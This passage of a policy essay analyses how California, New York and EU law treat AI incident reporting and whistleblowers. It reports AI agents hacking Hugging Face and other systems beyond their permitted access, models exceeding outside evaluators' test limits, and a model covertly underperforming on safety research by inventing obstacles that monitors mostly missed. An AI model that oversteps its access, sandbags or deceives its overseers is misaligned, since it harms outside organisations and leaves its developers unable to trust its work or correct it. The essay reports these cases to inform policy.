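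OpenAI also informed the EU's AI Office. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026) argues that the incident was reportable under the AI Act but that future ones may not be. The case for EU reporting is easier to make because GPT-5.6 Sol was involved. If the internal model had acted alone, OpenAI could have argued that the model had never reached the EU market.

State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the incident. That is plausible, because SB 1047's reporting rule included a model acting on its own without a user's request, and did not require injury. But the behaviour had to demonstrably increase the risk of critical harm, so the state could have had a similar argument about risk. Governor Newsom's spokesperson replied that Newsom had signed SB 53, which "was designed to be updated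 based on evolving threats and needs". OpenAI did not respond to Mission Local, but it had already called publicly for changes to the law.

Other incidents have gone unreported under SB 53. Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their models had gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems. OpenAI disclosed two further cases in which its models went beyond the intended limits of tests run by outside evaluators. The companies volunteered this information, which is some evidence that disclosure can work without a legal duty. But according to Mission Local, it was Reuters that linked OpenAI to a previously undisclosed incident in May, in which autonomous agents hijacked a German website.

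### Covert underperformance

On November 4, 2026, OpenAI disclosed in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* that its GPT-6 Astra model did worse work on some safety research without disclosing it. Staff had seen the model abandon working solutions and invent obstacles. On matched coding tasks, it completed about 10% of the graded items when OpenAI presented the work as safety research, and about 16% when OpenAI presented it as capabilities research.

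Inventing an obstacle is arguably a deceptive technique, and staff saw it outside a test for deception. But for the incident to be reportable, the model must also have used deception to subvert OpenAI's controls or monitoring. Doing a research task badly does not normally subvert either, and although OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the behaviour, the model may not have tried to hide it. The case for reporting would be stronger if the model had sabotaged a monitoring tool that OpenAI then relied on. The link to catastrophic risk is also indirect, because it depends on poor research leading to weaker safeguards later.

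So this behaviour probably falls outside SB 53. That is a serious omission if a company relies on an internal model to do its safety research. Poor work of this kind could affect the safeguards on every later model, and nobody outside the company would be able to notice.

### Whether to widen the definition

A spokesperson for the Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that the state does not expect a report under SB 53 each time an AI company has a cybersecurity problem. This makes practical sense because models often cheat on tasks during training. OpenAI notes that most of this cheating consists of simple shortcuts, such as finding the answers on a public website. If companies had to report every instance, officials would have little chance of finding the important ones. The Carnegie report lists how to triage incident information among the choices California faces in implementing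 the law.

The exclusion for evaluations is also sensible. Companies should try hard to make their models deceive them under controlled conditions, and a duty to report every success would give them a reason to try less hard. A report can itself be dangerous if it describes flaws the company has not yet fixed.

These arguments support leaving out trivial incidents and deliberate tests, but they are much weaker reasons for leaving out the theft of a frontier model's weights, or a break-in at another company, just because nobody was injured. Such events should be rare enough for officials to read every report, and companies could withhold the technical details until they had fixed the flaws. A narrow definition also makes it hard for the state to tell, when it receives no reports, whether companies have had no qualifying incidents or have failed to report them. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan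 said at the August hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53.

On August 21, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to frontier models in training or evaluation. Developers would have to monitor these models for potential serious incidents. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI defines these incidents narrowly, requiring conduct that could both bypass a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information. OpenAI also wants stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development.

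This proposal, which is not yet binding, would reach unreleased models and would have covered the attack on Hugging Face. But the monitoring duty would not cover agents that broke into only OpenAI's own systems, as they did between July 13 and 19, or a model that quietly did bad safety research. It might also miss a model that had finished its evaluations and gone into regular internal use. OpenAI had lobbied against SB 53 in 2025. Darren Kimura, an executive quoted in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), suggests that competitors may struggle to absorb the cost of such safeguards. Burdening competitors may be part of OpenAI's motive, but that is a weak argument against monitoring models that can hack other companies.

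Newsom issued an executive order in September. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) describes it as reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed two years earlier. The order requires state agencies to speed up work on the new laws about independent verifiers and AI auditors. It also convened experts to recommend changes to the state's AI safety laws and to explore how to shut down dangerous models. The order did not itself add to the incidents that companies must report, for internal or other models.

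The resulting plan came out on November 18. Besides independent testing, the Governor of California proposes baseline standards set by the state, wider incident reporting, and power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The state could also cap the development and use of AI that designs its own successors. These measures would apply to internal models, since the testing would cover training and development, and companies would do most work on self-improving AI in-house. They are only recommendations, so companies do not have to follow them yet.

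California is meanwhile suing OpenAI under an older law, the state's Unfair Competition Law. Attorney General Rob Bonta filed the suit on November 16, according to *‘Autonomous’ Hacking of Hugging Face Prompts CA to Sue OpenAI* (Lecher, 2026). He alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested a dangerous product without proper oversight and misled the public about it. He is seeking civil penalties and changes to the company's practices, so a court could limit internal testing before the legislature does. But Bonta was able to investigate because Hugging Face and OpenAI had both publicly disclosed the attack. If the agents had attacked only OpenAI's own network, the state might have heard about it only from an employee.

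## How employees who report concerns are protected

Staff are often the only people who can notice a problem with an internal model. Months before the attack on Hugging Face, two OpenAI employees warned executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to move fast to ship the models on time. This account comes from a letter that twenty House Democrats sent OpenAI on October 29, 2026, citing The New York Times. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) describes the letter. If the two employees had then gone to the authorities, their protection under SB 53 would have depended on their jobs, what they believed and whom they told.

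### Who can report what in California

SB 53 added sections 1107 to 1107.2 to California's Labor Code. They protect a "covered employee", meaning one responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. At the example company, the safety team that assessed the research model in January clearly qualifies, but the thirty researchers who use the model every day probably don't, even though they are the most likely to see it behave strangely.

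The employee must have "reasonable cause to believe" that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has violated SB 53's transparency rules.

Employees can be protected under California's law even if nobody has been hurt yet. The San Francisco Public Press, a local news outlet that investigated the law in December 2025, describes most reports as protected only after an injury or death, but this seems to confuse two provisions. The list of critical safety incidents, most of which require harm, determines which employees qualify for protection. Section 1107.1 sets out what those employees may report, and it doesn't require that anyone has already been harmed.

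A covered employee can report some things that the company does not have to report. For example, if someone steals the research model's weights and nobody has been hurt yet, an employee who reasonably believes that the theft creates a danger of catastrophe can tell the Attorney General immediately. The Labor Code sections also cover models below the computing threshold, as long as the employer is a frontier developer, because they refer to "foundation models" rather than frontier models.

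The threshold for reporting a danger is still high, because a catastrophic risk means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The employee needs reasonable cause, not proof, so Tracy Rosenberg of the advocacy group Oakland Privacy exaggerated when she told the Public Press that a whistleblower would need "a crystal ball". But Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, points out that reasonable cause is a stricter standard than the good-faith belief whistleblower laws usually require, and expects companies to litigate every qualifying phrase.

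Reporting a violation is easier because the employee doesn't have to predict a disaster. If the example company promised outside tests in its framework and then skipped them, it has broken the law. It has also broken the law if leaving February's changes out of its March summary made the summary misleading.

The employee may tell the Attorney General, a federal authority, a person with authority over the employee, or another covered employee who has authority to investigate, discover or correct the problem. Luskin finds it unclear whether a member of Congress counts as a federal authority. Journalists and outside researchers are not on the list. Neither is the Office of Emergency Services, which is odd because it receives the incident reports and the internal-use summaries. An employee who knows a summary is wrong would be safer telling the Attorney General, whose whistleblower hotline must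 keep callers' identities confidential during its initial review.

### The internal channel and retaliation cases

A large frontier developer must also give covered employees a way to report concerns to the company anonymously. It must update the person who made a report every month on its investigation and response. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and responses with its officers and directors, except any accused in the report. If the two OpenAI employees were covered and had used such a channel, OpenAI would have had to share their warning with its directors within about three months.

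An employee needs only a good-faith belief to use the channel, but the ban on retaliation applies only if the employee has reasonable cause for that belief. Read literally, these sections may not protect someone who reports a sincere but poorly founded worry and whose identity then leaks.

SB 53 also bans contracts that prevent protected disclosures. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes how Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher at OpenAI, risked nearly $2 million in equity in 2024 by refusing to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement. OpenAI backed down after media coverage. A company can no longer use such an agreement to keep a covered employee from going to the Attorney General, but SB 53 does not stop it from restricting public criticism.

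Suppose the example company dismisses a safety researcher two weeks after she tells the Attorney General about the skipped tests. In court, she must show that her report was more likely than not a contributing factor in her dismissal. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate, independent reasons. Vague complaints about her attitude probably wouldn't meet that standard, but records showing that the company had decided to close her team before she made the report might.

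An employee who sues over her dismissal can also ask for a temporary court order while the case continues. The court must grant appropriate relief if there is reasonable cause to believe the company broke the rules, and it must consider whether the dismissal would deter her colleagues from speaking up. An appeal does not suspend the order. If she wins, the court can make the company pay her legal fees.

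It is less clear whether a dismissed employee can get damages. Luskin notes that SB 53 doesn't specify back pay or compensatory and punitive damages. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) tells employers that covered employees can claim damages for any harm they suffer. The law firm is probably right in practice, because SB 53 lets employees combine its remedies with those of other state laws. But SB 53's civil penalties don't apply to retaliation, so a dismissed employee will usually have to bring the case herself. According to Luskin, SB 53 also permits arbitration agreements, which could keep the dispute out of open court.

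### Who is left out

Early drafts of SB 53 protected any employee, contractor, corporate officer or board member. Amendments in September 2025 narrowed this to employees with safety responsibilities. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists the removal of contractors among the changes that addressed opponents' concerns. The Public Press reports that contractors often outnumber employees in the AI industry, and that federal laws for aviation, cars and railways protect both groups. It concludes that SB 53 gives a misleading impression of broad protection.

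Sunny Gandhi of Encode, one of the bill's sponsors, defended the narrower version. He told the Public Press that if too many people have these protections, many more might use them unfairly against companies. He said the sponsors also took seriously the companies' wish to protect trade secrets.

SB 53 does not protect leaks to the press, so confidentiality is not a good reason to exclude contractors from its protections. A contractor who tells the Attorney General about skipped tests gives nothing to a competitor. Employees' reports are exempt from public-records requests, and the Attorney General must consider trade secrets before sharing them. Covering contractors would bring more reports and more work for the state, including some bad-faith complaints, but that is a reason to screen reports, not a strong reason to exclude contractors altogether.

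Section 1102.5, California's general whistleblower law, still protects employees outside the safety team. It covers any employee who tells a government agency, a manager or a colleague with power to act about something they reasonably believe violates the law. SB 53 expressly preserves these employees' right to report violations of SB 53 this way. If one of the thirty researchers discovers that the company has ignored its own framework and reports it, section 1102.5 protects that researcher.

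But if that researcher sees the model do something dangerous that breaks no law, section 1102.5 doesn't help. Thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind made this complaint in an open letter in 2024, as Sayidali and colleagues recall: the risks they feared were not yet illegal. SB 53 reduces the problem indirectly, because it turns a company's safety promises into legal duties. The more a company promises in its framework, the more its ordinary employees can safely report. (That gives a company one more reason to promise little.)

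So the criticism goes too far for employees who want to report a violation, but it is fairer for contractors and for staff who see a danger that isn't illegal. Greenberg Traurig warns companies about California's broad definitions of "employee" and its rules on joint employers, so some contractors may still qualify for protection. Luskin adds that employees can sue under the common law if their dismissal violates public policy.

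### New York's general whistleblower law

The RAISE Act has no whistleblower provisions, so employees in New York have to rely on section 740 of the state's Labor Law. That section provides most of the missing protection and is in some ways stronger than California's special rules. Since 2022 it has protected all employees, former employees and individual independent contractors. They can report what they reasonably believe to be a violation of the law or "a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety", and the danger does not have to involve a minimum of 50 casualties. All thirty researchers would qualify if they worked in the New York office.

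Section 740 protects reports to a supervisor or a public body, which includes legislators as well as regulators. Before going to a public body, the employee must generally make a good-faith effort to tell the employer, with exceptions such as when the danger is imminent and serious. That requirement may deter an employee who fears being identified, and section 740 doesn't require companies to offer an anonymous channel. The employer can defend itself by showing that it acted for reasons other than the report, and the statute doesn't require clear and convincing evidence of those reasons.

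### The EU rules and employees in the United States

Since August 2, 2026, Article 87 of the AI Act has extended the EU's Whistleblower Directive to people who report infringements of the Act. Member states had to put the directive into national law by December 17, 2021, but had until December 17, 2023, to require internal reporting channels at companies with 50 to 249 workers.

The EU whistleblower directive covers contractors, former staff and job applicants as well as employees. To be protected, they need reasonable grounds to believe that their information is true and concerns a breach of the rules. An employee who reasonably thought that the AI Act applied to an internal model should therefore keep their protection even if a court later disagreed. If the company dismisses an employee after a report, courts presume retaliation unless the company proves that it had other, justified grounds.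 Unlike California's special rules, the directive also protects some public disclosures, for example when the authorities have failed to act in time or the danger to the public is imminent.

The AI Office opened an online tool for anonymous reports in November 2025. Reports to EU bodies get the same protection as reports to national authorities. But the directive covers reports of breaches, and a dangerous model may not breach any law. The Code of Practice goes further. In Measure 8.3, signatories promise to promote a "healthy risk culture", and the Code's examples of this include not retaliating against workers who give the authorities information about systemic risks. Because this is only an example of good practice, the promise is fairly weak, and a dismissed worker probably couldn't sue over it.

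An employee in the example company's Dublin office can rely on the Irish law that implements the directive, but a colleague in San Francisco probably can't. She can send a report to the AI Office, but if she has a California contract and the company fires her, she will almost certainly need a remedy under American law. The AI Office is neither the Attorney General nor a federal authority, and section 1102.5 probably doesn't cover reports to foreign agencies. She would do better to report to California's Attorney General as well, ideally first.

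### The OpenAI dismissals

Around October 1, 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers: Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. OpenAI said they had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). According to the House Democrats' letter, OpenAI reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages turned on in Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research.

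The three deny sharing confidential information outside the company. Korbak said he was told the reason was how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. He said talking to METR was his job. Koch (2026) summarises the other two accounts, also public, in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, a commentary critical of OpenAI. Wang said she had opened an executive's email by accident and reported it within minutes. Balesni said he was told that OpenAI no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations.

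Whichever account is right, SB 53 does not protect a disclosure to METR as such, because METR is a private organisation with no authority over OpenAI's staff and its investigators are not OpenAI employees. OpenAI's invitation to the investigators doesn't change this. Section 1102.5 doesn't cover disclosures to private evaluators either. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Charlie Bullock of the legal research organisation LawAI, who says that he knows of no law protecting disclosures to outside safety organisations and that there probably shouldn't be one.

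This does not settle whether the dismissals were lawful. If any of the three researchers had also raised a protected concern with a manager, and that contributed to their dismissal, they could still have a claim. Safety researchers are also among the employees at an AI company most likely to be covered.

There is a reasonable case for protecting some disclosures to evaluators. When a company uses a model only internally, an evaluator may be the only outsider who knows enough to judge a warning about it. Bullock's caution makes sense for organisations that employees choose themselves, since those organisations may owe the company no duty of secrecy. It is less convincing for an evaluator that the company has hired and bound to confidentiality, and legislators could protect disclosures to those evaluators alone. Until they do, a California employee who thinks an evaluator is getting incomplete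 information should take the concern to a manager or the Attorney General.
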